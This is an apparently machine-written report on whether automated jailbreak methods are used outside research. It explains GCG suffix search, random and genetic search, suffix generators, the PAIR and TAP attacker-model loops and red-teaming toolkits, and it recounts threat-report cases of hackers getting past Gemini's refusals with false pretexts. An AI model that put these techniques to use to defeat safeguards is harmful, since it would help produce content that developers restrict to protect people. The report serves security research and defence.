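# Whether Automated Jailbreak Methods Are Used Outside Research

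## What counts as automated jailbreaking, and as use outside research?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of the jailbreaks that users share are ordinary prose, such as a story, a false job title, or an instruction to play a character. Researchers have also built programs that find jailbreaks automatically, and many papers measure how well these programs work in the laboratory. There is far less evidence about whether anyone else runs them, and the answer depends on how one defines "automated" and "use outside research".

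### Why models refuse, and what an attacker has access to

After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer fine-tunes it, training it further to refuse harmful requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) calls this step safety alignment and describes it as standard practice. A company that builds a product on the model can add its own restrictions in a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before anything the user types.

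Safety training does not remove what the model learned earlier, and it leaves gaps. The US standards body NIST (2025) groups handmade jailbreaks by two of these gaps. Some prompts create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance by giving it a role in which refusing would be out of character. Others write the request in a form that the model can interpret but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a less common language.

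Definitions of "jailbreak" differ on whether the term covers changes to the model itself. NIST defines a jailbreak as something the user submits to the model. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, also counts changes to the model, such as retraining a downloaded copy until it stops refusing. The narrower definition suits this report's question because someone who has removed a model's refusals no longer needs a jailbreak and has not searched for one.

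An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and get replies. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, adds a gray-box case in between, where the attacker also gets limited signals such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

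*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) describes white-box methods as often infeasible against proprietary models because developers keep those models' parameters private. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and so have white-box access to it. An attacker can also find an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one, a technique called transfer. NIST treats transfer as a feasible way to attack closed systems, so keeping parameters private does not by itself rule out gradient-based attacks.

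### Three automated families, and prompts written by hand

In a suffix search, an algorithm changes a string of text attached to a harmful request and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to pick the changes. The adversarial suffix it produces is usually gibberish to a human reader.

In an attacker-model loop, one language model writes a jailbreak attempt, a program sends it to the target, and the first model revises the attempt based on the reply. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gives the example of PAIR, a method that needs only black-box access.

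In security, red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teaming toolkit is software that runs a library of known attacks against a model and scores the replies. Promptfoo, which makes one such toolkit, presents it in *MITRE ATLAS* as a way for developers to find weaknesses in their own applications.

The alternative to all of these is the hand-written prompt, which a person composes in readable language. *A Causal Perspective* finds that templates wrapping a harmful request in a scenario such as role-play are especially common among the jailbreaks that online communities share.

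The line between hand-written and automated attacks is less clear than the definitions suggest. According to another review, *SoK* (2026), most published attacks still rely heavily on strategies that people designed, and existing techniques are not yet fully automated. The same attack can also exist in both forms. Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns, began as a manual technique, and its inventors then used a language model to write the prompts.

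A workable test for whether a jailbreak is automated is whether software generates or selects the candidate prompts and uses the results to decide what to try or keep. If a person writes one prompt and a script pastes it in front of ten thousand requests, only the delivery is automated. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) draws a similar line between attacks that fill in a template and attacks in which a language model generates the prompts. Toolkits that replay a fixed library of prompts are a marginal case. They generate no new prompts, but they count because they find out which ones work on a given target.

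An investigator who sees a string of gibberish at the end of a request can infer that a program probably generated it. A fluent paragraph claiming that the user is a security auditor could have come from a person or an attacker-model loop, and the investigator may not be able to tell which from the text alone. Threat reports, in which AI companies and security firms describe misuse they have observed, are therefore better suited to revealing suffix search than attacker-model loops.

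### Who counts as outside research

Six groups jailbreak models: academics (and their colleagues in company laboratories), paid testers, competition entrants, hobbyists, criminals and state hackers. "Research" here means work done to publish or report a weakness. This includes academics' work but not that of criminals and state hackers, together called threat actors, whose use of automated jailbreaking would matter most.

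Hobbyists are also outside research, and they are numerous, though many are harmless and some are useful. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a 2025 survey of chatbot users, 13.4% of participants had tried to jailbreak a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2% to explore its limits and 13.2% to get specific information. Some gave more than one reason. These figures cover attempts of every kind, including a single typed sentence. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports similar motives from its interviews: curiosity, fun, and credit for popular posts. Many "leisure" red teamers also wanted to expose risks so that developers would fix them, which makes their activity close to research but not quite part of it.

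Paid testers are a borderline case because their work is for research, but they often come from outside it. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, invited 405 people to attack a defence it was developing. It asked applicants whether they were newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, who make a living reporting flaws to companies for payment. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before. Their habits are some evidence of what skilled outsiders do, but unlike criminals, they had permission and the prospect of payment for testing.

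Competition entrants are borderline for much the same reason. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free platform where people attack language models set up as puzzles. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but they solved 69.5% of the challenges they took on, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

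That 5.2% is probably the share of pairings of a user with a challenge in which automation appeared, although the paper describes it as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,600 pairings, and automation appeared in 347 of them, or 5.2%.

Crucible is a favourable setting for automation because the platform invites attacks and supplies sample code for sending them by program. Few entrants did so, which is mild evidence that people prefer typing even when nothing prevents scripting. In many of the puzzles, the player has to extract a protected secret or override an instruction, which is related to getting harmful help but not the same. "Automated" in these data also means any scripted session, so the share of entrants running a suffix search or an attacker-model loop could be much smaller. Skill may also explain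 part of the gap in success, since people who can write a script may be better at the puzzles anyway.

Paid testers and competition entrants can show what capable people choose to do when attacking is allowed, but they cannot show misuse.

### A ladder of use

The word "use" is too broad to be helpful on its own, because it covers acts as different as recommending GCG on a forum and robbing a company with its help. MITRE faced the same problem and, in its *Updates* (2025), introduced three grades of evidence for each technique in its catalogue: Feasible, when it has worked in research; Demonstrated, when it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system; and Realized, when a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets readers sort the catalogue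 by these grades.

MITRE's scale has no grade between demonstration and incident, where much of the evidence on automated jailbreaking falls. A finer scale has five levels.

| Rung | What the person has done | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing | Talked about an automated method | Forum posts, chat channels, sellers' advertisements |
| Downloading | Obtained the code | Counts on code-sharing sites; files on an attacker's machine |
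| Running | Pointed the program at a model | The model provider's logs; session records from an attacker's machine |
| Succeeding | Obtained usable help that the model would otherwise have refused | Transcripts that include the replies |
| Causing harm | Used that help against a victim | An investigation that traces the damage back to the reply |

Evidence for one level does not establish the next. For example, download counts don't show who downloaded the code, and students and companies testing their own products download it too.

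Logs are better for separating scripts from people. Mulla and colleagues first counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests in total or more than 40 in any minute. They then trained a classifier on features such as the number of requests, the spread of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing, and had language models judge doubtful sessions. They marked 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated, and acknowledge that methodical humans probably produced some of them. An AI company could do something similar with its own traffic.

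However, the target provider's logs don't show a suffix search run on a downloaded model. The search happens on the attacker's own computer, and the provider receives only the finished suffix. MITRE notes more generally that testing an attack against an offline copy is hard to detect. For this kind of search, evidence of the third rung may exist only on the attacker's machine.

A successful jailbreak also needs a definition. In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) point out that many evaluations count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is vague or incomplete. They separate refusals, unrelated answers and actionable answers, and found that a language model used as a grader often labelled vague replies as actionable. Only actionable answers are useful to a criminal, so a high attack success rate in a paper (the share of harmful requests for which an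 attack gets a reply judged harmful) may overstate how useful the method is in practice.

People can also use the product of an automated method without running the method themselves. Some suffixes work on many requests besides the one the algorithm found them for, and anyone can copy a suffix that a researcher has published. Copying a suffix is not evidence that a person can run the method that produced it.

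In its catalogue, MITRE grades "LLM Jailbreak" as Realized, the highest level. But the entry covers hand-written role-play, algorithmic search and the editing of model parameters, and a real incident involving any one of them would justify the grade. The grade alone therefore doesn't show which of these methods has been used in a real incident.

The same catalogue offers a more informative comparison in its entries on attacks against predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or score things. There, MITRE grades manual modification of an input as Realized, but white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer only as Demonstrated. This is what we would expect if real attackers worked by hand and only researchers used the algorithms. But because these grades concern a different kind of system, they only suggest that the same is true for chatbots.

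### Automating the jailbreak and automating the hack

Automated jailbreaking is easily confused with automated cyberattacks. In automated jailbreaking, a program searches for wording that gets past a model's refusals. In an automated cyberattack, a model that is already complying scans networks, writes malicious code and steals passwords with little supervision. Either can occur without the other. An attacker can type one prompt by hand and then let the model hack for two weeks, or use a program to find a prompt suffix that gets the model to write a single phishing email.

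News coverage can confuse automated jailbreaking with automated attacks by a jailbroken AI. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an intrusion that an AI agent carried out largely unattended. The article mentions one jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters and no automated search for prompts, though its headline might suggest that the jailbreaking was automated too.

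Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a similar, earlier case, in which hackers "manipulated" Claude into performing intrusions with minimal human oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* described this as an attack with "a jailbroken version of Claude", which sounds like altered software.

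Security firms' terms can be misleading in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens by describing threat actors moving "beyond basic prompting" to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. These are offensive agent frameworks, software that lets language models run hacking tools against computer systems. Such a framework could in principle include an attacker-model loop for dealing with refusals, but autonomous hacking does not require one.

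Statistics on AI-assisted cyberattacks need the same care. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a human in 197. The first two categories together grew from none of 27 incidents in 2024 to 79 of 177 in 2026. The tracker warns that it counts only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. Its categories also measure how much of the hacking the AI did, not whether a jailbreak was automated. An attack in the most autonomous category may have begun with a prompt someone wrote by hand, or with a model that never refused such requests.

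## How do suffix search, attacker-model loops and red-teaming toolkits work?

The three families of automated jailbreaking differ mainly in the feedback they use. A suffix search uses numbers that a model computes internally, such as the probability of each possible next word. An attacker-model loop needs only the text of the target's replies. Toolkits mostly replay stored attacks, though some also include attacker-model loops. The feedback determines what equipment a user needs and how much of the work the target's provider could observe.

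### What GCG tries to achieve

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented GCG, a method for choosing tokens automatically. The program leaves the user's harmful request unchanged, appends a suffix to it, and then changes the suffix one token at a time.

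To decide whether a change helps, the program needs a score. Whether the model complied would be a poor one, because almost every early attempt ends in a refusal, and a refusal gives no hint of which token to change. GCG instead scores how likely the model is to begin its reply with an agreeing opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* the opening, the quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

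*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

The probability of the whole opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the opening becomes more likely. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin with the phrase.

The method targets only the opening of the reply because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to give the content. Zou and colleagues considered targeting one complete harmful answer, but many different answers would serve, and they vary with each request. They also considered targeting only the word "Sure", but a suffix telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would make that word likely too, so the target phrase repeats the request.

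Later methods mostly kept this loss and changed the search. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending against suffix attacks, treats this loss as their common objective.

### One step of the search

Suffix search is difficult because there are so many possible suffixes. For a model with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, Du and colleagues put the number of 20-token suffixes above 10<sup>100</sup>. Changing just one token gives about two million options (20 positions times 100,000 tokens), and testing them all would require running the model two million times for a single step.

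GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of that work. It represents each position in the suffix as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is one and the rest are zero. The gradient gives each entry a slope, which measures how fast the loss would change if a little of that token were mixed in. The predicted change in loss from a swap is the replacement token's slope minus the current token's slope. A single gradient calculation yields predictions for every token at every position, but they are rough because a real swap replaces the whole token and the loss does not change along a straight line.

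At each step, the program shortlists the replacements with the lowest predicted loss for every position. It then draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each one and records the actual loss. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The name includes "greedy" because the program takes the best immediate improvement without planning ahead.

An invented example shows why the program checks its predictions. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to write poems, and the target opening is "Sure, a poem", counted as three tokens. With the meaningless suffix "lamp green seven", the model gives these tokens probabilities of 2%, 50% and 80%. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the loss is −ln 0.008, or 4.83. The program draws three swaps from its shortlists and tests them:

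| Swap | Predicted change in loss | True loss | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| "lamp" to "piano" | −0.7 | 4.93 | 0.7% |
| "green" to "river" | −1.2 | 3.91 | 2.0% |
| "seven" to "cloud" | −0.8 | 3.44 | 3.2% |

The gradient ranked "river" highest, but "cloud" worked better, and "piano" made the suffix worse. The program keeps "lamp green cloud", computes new gradients and repeats the process. The result is usually gibberish because nothing in the procedure rewards readable text.

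In their experiments, Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix and a shortlist of 256 replacements per position. The program tested 512 swaps in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 swaps for one suffix. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked in nearly the same way but chose a single position before testing replacements. GCG drew swaps from all positions at once, which made it far more successful than AutoPrompt with the same number of tests.

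### One suffix for many requests and models

A suffix fitted to one request may fail on another. To find one that works on several, the program adds up the losses for those requests, each with its own agreeing opening, and looks for swaps that lower the total. It limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all those so far, which gave better results than fitting all the requests at once.

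Gradients can be added across models in the same way, but this is simple only when the models divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise the gradients do not line up. To find suffixes that would also work on commercial models, Zou and colleagues fitted suffixes to 25 requests on two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight chat model. One run also included two sizes of a second model, Guanaco.

Finding such a universal suffix requires access to a model's weights and a powerful processor, but someone without either can reuse it by pasting it after a new request, at least until the provider blocks that string or changes the model.

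### Why a low loss can still end in refusal

The loss is a proxy for success, and it can improve without the attack working. In the poem example, the best swap raises the probability of "Sure" from 2% to only 8%, so the model would still very likely begin with another word. If the reply opens with an apology, it tends to continue as a refusal.

Liao and Sun (2024) found in *AmpleGCG* that some suffixes in real searches had a low loss overall but a high loss on the first token, so the model opened with a refusal and never reached the part of the target phrase that the search had made likely. GCG also discarded working suffixes because their total loss was higher. When the researchers tried every candidate from the search on a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, the share of 30 requests with at least one working suffix rose from 20% to 77%.

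Plain GCG can run on the loss alone, but a user who wants to identify these extra suffixes also needs to generate replies and judge whether each is harmful.

### Variants that refine the gradient search

*Claudini* counts more than 30 descendants of GCG. Many keep GCG's basic step and change something around it. To save time, since plain GCG took tens of minutes per prompt, Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, average the current gradient with earlier ones, which keeps the search direction steadier between steps. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists other changes: different target phrases, better starting suffixes, a penalty on refusals, and placing the tokens somewhere other than the end. Its own method runs several short searches and continues the promising ones, instead of running one long search.

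These refinements make the search faster or more reliable, but the user still needs the weights of some model. Designing the algorithm, however, may no longer require a person. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents a library of existing suffix searches, a script for scoring new ones and a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the score to write the next. Their best algorithm succeeded against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI on 80% of 40 harmful requests that it had not been fitted to, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

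Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published ideas. An agent that started with only GCG and internet access did much worse than one with the full library. The experiment also used a computing cluster and full access to the target's weights. The results suggest that coding agents can replace much of the expertise needed to improve a suffix search, but not the access or the hardware.

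### Random search without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, search without using the gradient. Their program changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it raises the probability of the reply starting with a word such as "Sure". It repeats this up to 10,000 times. It needs only the logarithm of that probability as feedback, which some providers return alongside the text. This gray-box access, described earlier, makes a direct search possible on certain closed models.

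The method also relies on human writing. The researchers wrote a prompt template by hand, inserted each harmful request into it, and added the suffix at the end. The template alone succeeded on all 50 test requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, but on none with the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Adding random search raised the success rate on the Llama model to 50%, and starting each difficult search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%.

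Providers can block this kind of search by withholding the probabilities, as Anthropic did with Claude. Andriushchenko and colleagues also mention two earlier attacks on OpenAI models that stopped working when the company changed how one of its programming options affected the reported probabilities.

### Genetic search over readable text

Other researchers wanted to automate jailbreaks without producing gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch because it flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a jailbreak written by a person and uses a language model to reword it many times, producing a set of readable prompts. It then scores each prompt with the same loss as GCG and combines the best ones to make new prompts.

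The program breeds new prompts at two levels. Within sentences, it replaces words with near-synonyms that tend to appear in high-scoring prompts. Between prompts, it swaps whole sentences, and a language model rewords some of the new prompts to add variety. The best prompts pass unchanged into the next round, so the top score never falls. The search ends when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or when the program reaches its limit.

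AutoDAN needs a decent hand-written jailbreak to start from, so its output looks more like something a person would write. It uses no gradients but still needs the probability of the target phrase, which in practice usually means running a copy of the model. Someone who already has a working jailbreak may see little reason to evolve it.

### Models that write suffixes

A suffix search must start over for each new request unless it is looking for a universal suffix. Training a generator does most of that work in advance. Liao and Sun collected successful GCG suffixes for 318 requests and trained a language model to produce similar ones. Given a new request, the model generates 200 suffixes in about four seconds. The suffixes are as unreadable as its training examples, and a user still has to test them to see which work.

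*AdvPrompter* (2024) describes a generator that produces more natural-looking suffixes, each fitted to a particular request. It writes one in one or two seconds, whereas the searches it was tested against took between 20 minutes and several hours. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) describes a generator that, unlike AdvPrompter's, doesn't need the target's internal numbers. It first learns from readable suffixes that an uncensored model wrote. A statistical model then predicts which of the generator's suffixes are worth sending to the target, a judge model scores the replies, and the researchers retrain the generator to favour the suffixes that scored well.

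Each of these generators is demanding to train but not to run. A criminal who didn't understand the search behind a generator could in principle still use one that researchers had published. This would still count as automated jailbreaking under the test set out earlier if software tried the suffixes and kept those that worked.

### Attacker-model loops

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, which automates what a person does when rewriting a refused prompt. It uses three models. The attacker receives a description of the harmful content to obtain and writes a prompt, which the target answers. A judge scores whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker, which assesses what went wrong and writes another version. The attacker keeps the full history of attempts,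 while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

The attacker's instructions suggest one of three approaches: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. Role-play worked best in tests on Vicuna. The standard version of PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three rounds each, for at most 90 queries to the target. Chao and colleagues chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second query and further rounds added little. In very long runs, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. PAIR therefore seems to succeed more by trying many different drafts than by refining them.

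The choice of attacker model also affects the results. Mixtral, an open-weight model, outperformed the larger GPT-3.5 in this role. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-3.5 less effective, because a safety-trained model may refuse to write jailbreaks. They also found it easier to keep the open-weight models to the required output format.

The loop stops too early if the judge accepts a useless answer, and wastes queries if it rejects a good one. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but accepted 16% of the replies they had rejected. The researchers chose Llama Guard, a free safety classifier, as their judge. It wrongly accepted only 7% but missed 47% of real jailbreaks. A criminal could read the replies instead of using a judge, but the attack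 would then be less automated.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a method called TAP, which explores several rewrites of each prompt. In every round it does four things:

1. The attacker writes several new versions of each surviving prompt (four in the main experiments).
2. An evaluator model discards versions that have drifted away from the original request. A question about cutting down a stop sign, for instance, might have turned into one about repairing it.
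3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers. If one is a full jailbreak, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

PAIR is the special case of TAP that writes one new version of the prompt at a time and discards none. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions. The paper builds on TAP by giving the attacker different identities to write from.

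Mehrotra and colleagues tested each addition by removing it. Against GPT-4 Turbo, full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%. Without the check for drift, it fell to 72% and the average number of queries more than doubled, because off-topic prompts used up queries and could displace better ones from the top ten.

TAP averaged about 12 to 29 queries per request on most of the models tested, but 116 on Claude 3 Opus. These figures exclude calls to the attacker and the evaluator. With ten surviving prompts and four versions of each, TAP can write and check 40 drafts in one round, so the total number of model calls is much higher than the query count.

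Researchers often compare these few dozen queries with GCG's 256,000 and conclude that loops are far more efficient. The comparison is fair for computing time, since Chao and colleagues found that PAIR took about half a minute per jailbreak and GCG nearly two hours on a high-end processor. But it is misleading for detection, because GCG's test runs stay on the attacker's own machine, while PAIR's queries all reach the provider as a series of attempts at the same harmful request.

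### What the toolkits contain

Three well-known red-teaming toolkits are garak, PyRIT and promptfoo. All are free and open-source, and companies now develop them for people who test AI products.

The chip maker NVIDIA hosts garak's development. *garak* (2024) compares the tool to Nmap, a program that security staff use to scan computer networks, and identifies its intended users as penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems, and security teams that want to check new models routinely. The tool's main parts are "generators", which connect it to the system under test; "probes", which send the attacks; "detectors", which check the replies for a particular failure; and "buffs", which alter prompts before they go out, for instance by translating or encoding them.

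According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the current release, 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes. Many test for problems other than jailbreaks, such as leaked data or invented facts. The jailbreak probes include well-known hand-written prompts and an implementation of TAP. Some probes are labelled with techniques catalogued in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, the interview study of people who attack chatbots, so NVIDIA's scanner now automatically runs methods that hobbyists worked out by hand.

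By default, garak runs all of its active probes and requests several replies to each prompt. One line in NVIDIA's example report covers 840 replies, so any provider that monitors its traffic would easily notice a full scan. The scan produces failure rates for each kind of attack and a log of the prompts that succeeded, and this log would be as useful to an attacker as to a developer.

PyRIT comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products before release. Microsoft (2024) released it for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. By October of that year, according to *PyRIT* (2024), the team had used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits it with moving the team from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support. The team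 made this change partly because models do not always give the same answer, so a tester has to repeat an attack to estimate how often it works. The paper also acknowledges that a more powerful tool can do more harm as well as more good.

PyRIT's structure resembles garak's. It has targets, attack techniques, scorers for the replies, and "converters" that transform a prompt. AppSec Santa, a security-tools website, lists converters that encode text, replace letters with look-alikes or turn text into another medium. PyRIT can also run multi-turn attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates version 1.0.0, which adopted some of garak's techniques, to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. Microsoft (2025) has built PyRIT into a testing service on Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications.

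The software has become easier to use. Microsoft's *PyRIT* now has a graphical interface as well as programming tools, and its makers tell newcomers they do not need red-teaming experience to take part.

Promptfoo is aimed more at software developers. It began in 2024 as an open-source program for comparing prompts and models and grew into a commercial security platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). It tests applications for jailbreaks, data leaks, unsafe use of connected tools, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. Developers can set it to run automatically whenever an application's code changes.

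OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes a tool for attacking chatbots. Promptfoo now describes itself as part of OpenAI, and its code is still under an open licence, so anyone can download it. OpenAI said in the announcement that Promptfoo's customers included more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Because toolkits contain methods from the other families, finding one on a criminal's computer would not show which kind of attack the person had run. A garak user might have replayed a famous role-play prompt from 2023 or used TAP to generate new ones.

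### What each family demands of its user

The table below compares what a user needs for each family. "Queries" means messages to the target model, not test runs on a local copy. The skill entries are judgements based on what the user has to set up. Basani and Zhang rate the readability of GCG's output as low, that of AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and PAIR as medium, and that of TAP and their own method as high.

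| Family | Model weights | Graphics processors | Queries to the target | Judge | Skill | Readable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient suffix search (GCG) | Yes, of the target or a stand-in | Yes, with large memory | None during the search; a few to try the result | Optional, but finds more working suffixes | High: running and adjusting machine-learning code | No |
| Random suffix search | No, if the provider returns probabilities | No, if the provider returns probabilities | Up to 10,000 per search | Needed to confirm success | Medium: scripting and a good hand-written template | Template yes, suffix no |
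| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Usually, to obtain probabilities | Usually | None if run on a local copy | A list of refusal phrases is enough | High, plus an existing jailbreak to start from | Mostly |
| Trained suffix generator | Often for training; GASP does not need the target's | Yes for training, fewer to run | From one to hundreds per request | Needed to pick out what works | High to train, lower to run a finished one | Depends on the training examples |
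| Attacker-model loop (PAIR, TAP) | No | No, if the other models run online | Usually tens, sometimes over 100 | Yes, though a person could do it | Medium: scripting and a cooperative attacker model | Yes |
| Red-teaming toolkit | No, for stored attacks | No, for stored attacks | Often thousands for a full scan | Included | Low to medium: installing it and connecting a target | Mostly, apart from encoded prompts |

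## How do attackers in published threat reports get past refusals?

In threat reports from Google and Anthropic, attackers who meet a refusal usually claim a false role, reword the request, split the work into harmless-looking pieces, or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Google's reports up to May 2026 and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describe no criminal or state hacker who used a suffix search, an attacker-model loop or a red-teaming toolkit to get past a refusal. In the closest case, an AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would expose its hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Microsoft also publish threat reports, but this paragraph draws only on Google's and Anthropic's.

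### What Google and Anthropic can see

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report draws on activity on Gemini, Google's AI model, the group's own research, and the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. The group can therefore see what people type into Gemini, and sometimes what an attacker left on a victim's network.

Google sees much less of what happens on other companies' models. The same report describes a script that criminals planned to use to get past two-factor authentication on many systems at once. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw the script relies on, because the script had textbook formatting, tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. But Google does not believe the model was Gemini, so it had the script but not the conversation that produced it. It could not tell from the script whether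 the model had refused at first, or what the criminals did if it had.

Anthropic sees conversations with Claude, along with account and network data. It often catches influence operations during preparation, but it cannot see them once they go live. It also cannot see every conversation. One reseller gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and hid the content by using a service that retains no data. A Chinese developer of electronic-warfare software ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic would not have seen any attempt to jailbreak the second model.

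Both companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, and Google presents selected examples. Counting the published cases therefore doesn't measure how common each method is.

### False roles in Google's reports

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described only a handful of low-effort attempts to jailbreak Gemini. The attackers used publicly available prompts, rephrased their requests, or repeated them.

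By November 2025, some attackers were getting past Gemini's refusals by lying about why they wanted help. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the hacker had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people break into practice systems, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the real system. The hacker later used the same lie when asking for help with phishing, attacks on particular software, and web shells, which are scripts that give an intruder remote control of a web server.

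This is roughly what PAIR automates, but here a person did it, apparently changing the story only once. The pretext was also hard for Gemini to detect because, as Google points out, the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

The second case in that report involves Muddy Water, an Iranian state hacking group that Google tracks as TEMP.Zagros. When Gemini refused to help with research for custom malware, members of the group claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. While asking for help with a script, they revealed its encryption key and the address of the server that controlled their malware, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

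In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese state group, had used a similar approach. APT31 told Gemini to act as a cybersecurity expert and made up a scenario in which a security researcher was trying out a hacking tool. It then had the model analyse attack techniques and the results of tests against specific targets in the United States.

Another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused when the group tried to build things that broke Google's policies, and Google mentions no pretext or other workaround. Some attackers may find a model useful enough for other work even if it refuses their worst requests.

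The February report also describes criminals who got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to host malicious instructions without asking for anything that looked harmful. They asked for a guide to fixing a common computer problem, such as a full disk, and supplied their own malicious command as the solution. They then used the chatbot's sharing feature to create a public link to the conversation and bought advertisements that led people to it. Google describes this as bypassing safety guardrails, but the criminals did it by hiding the command's purpose from the model, which needed no unusual wording.

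Google adds that during 2025 it observed no "direct attacks on frontier models" by the state hackers and influence operators it tracks. This is weaker evidence against automated jailbreaking than it sounds. The phrase must mean something narrower than jailbreaks in general, because the same report describes APT31's invented scenario. Google contrasts these groups with companies and researchers who tried to copy its models, so it seems to mean attacks in which the model itself is the target.

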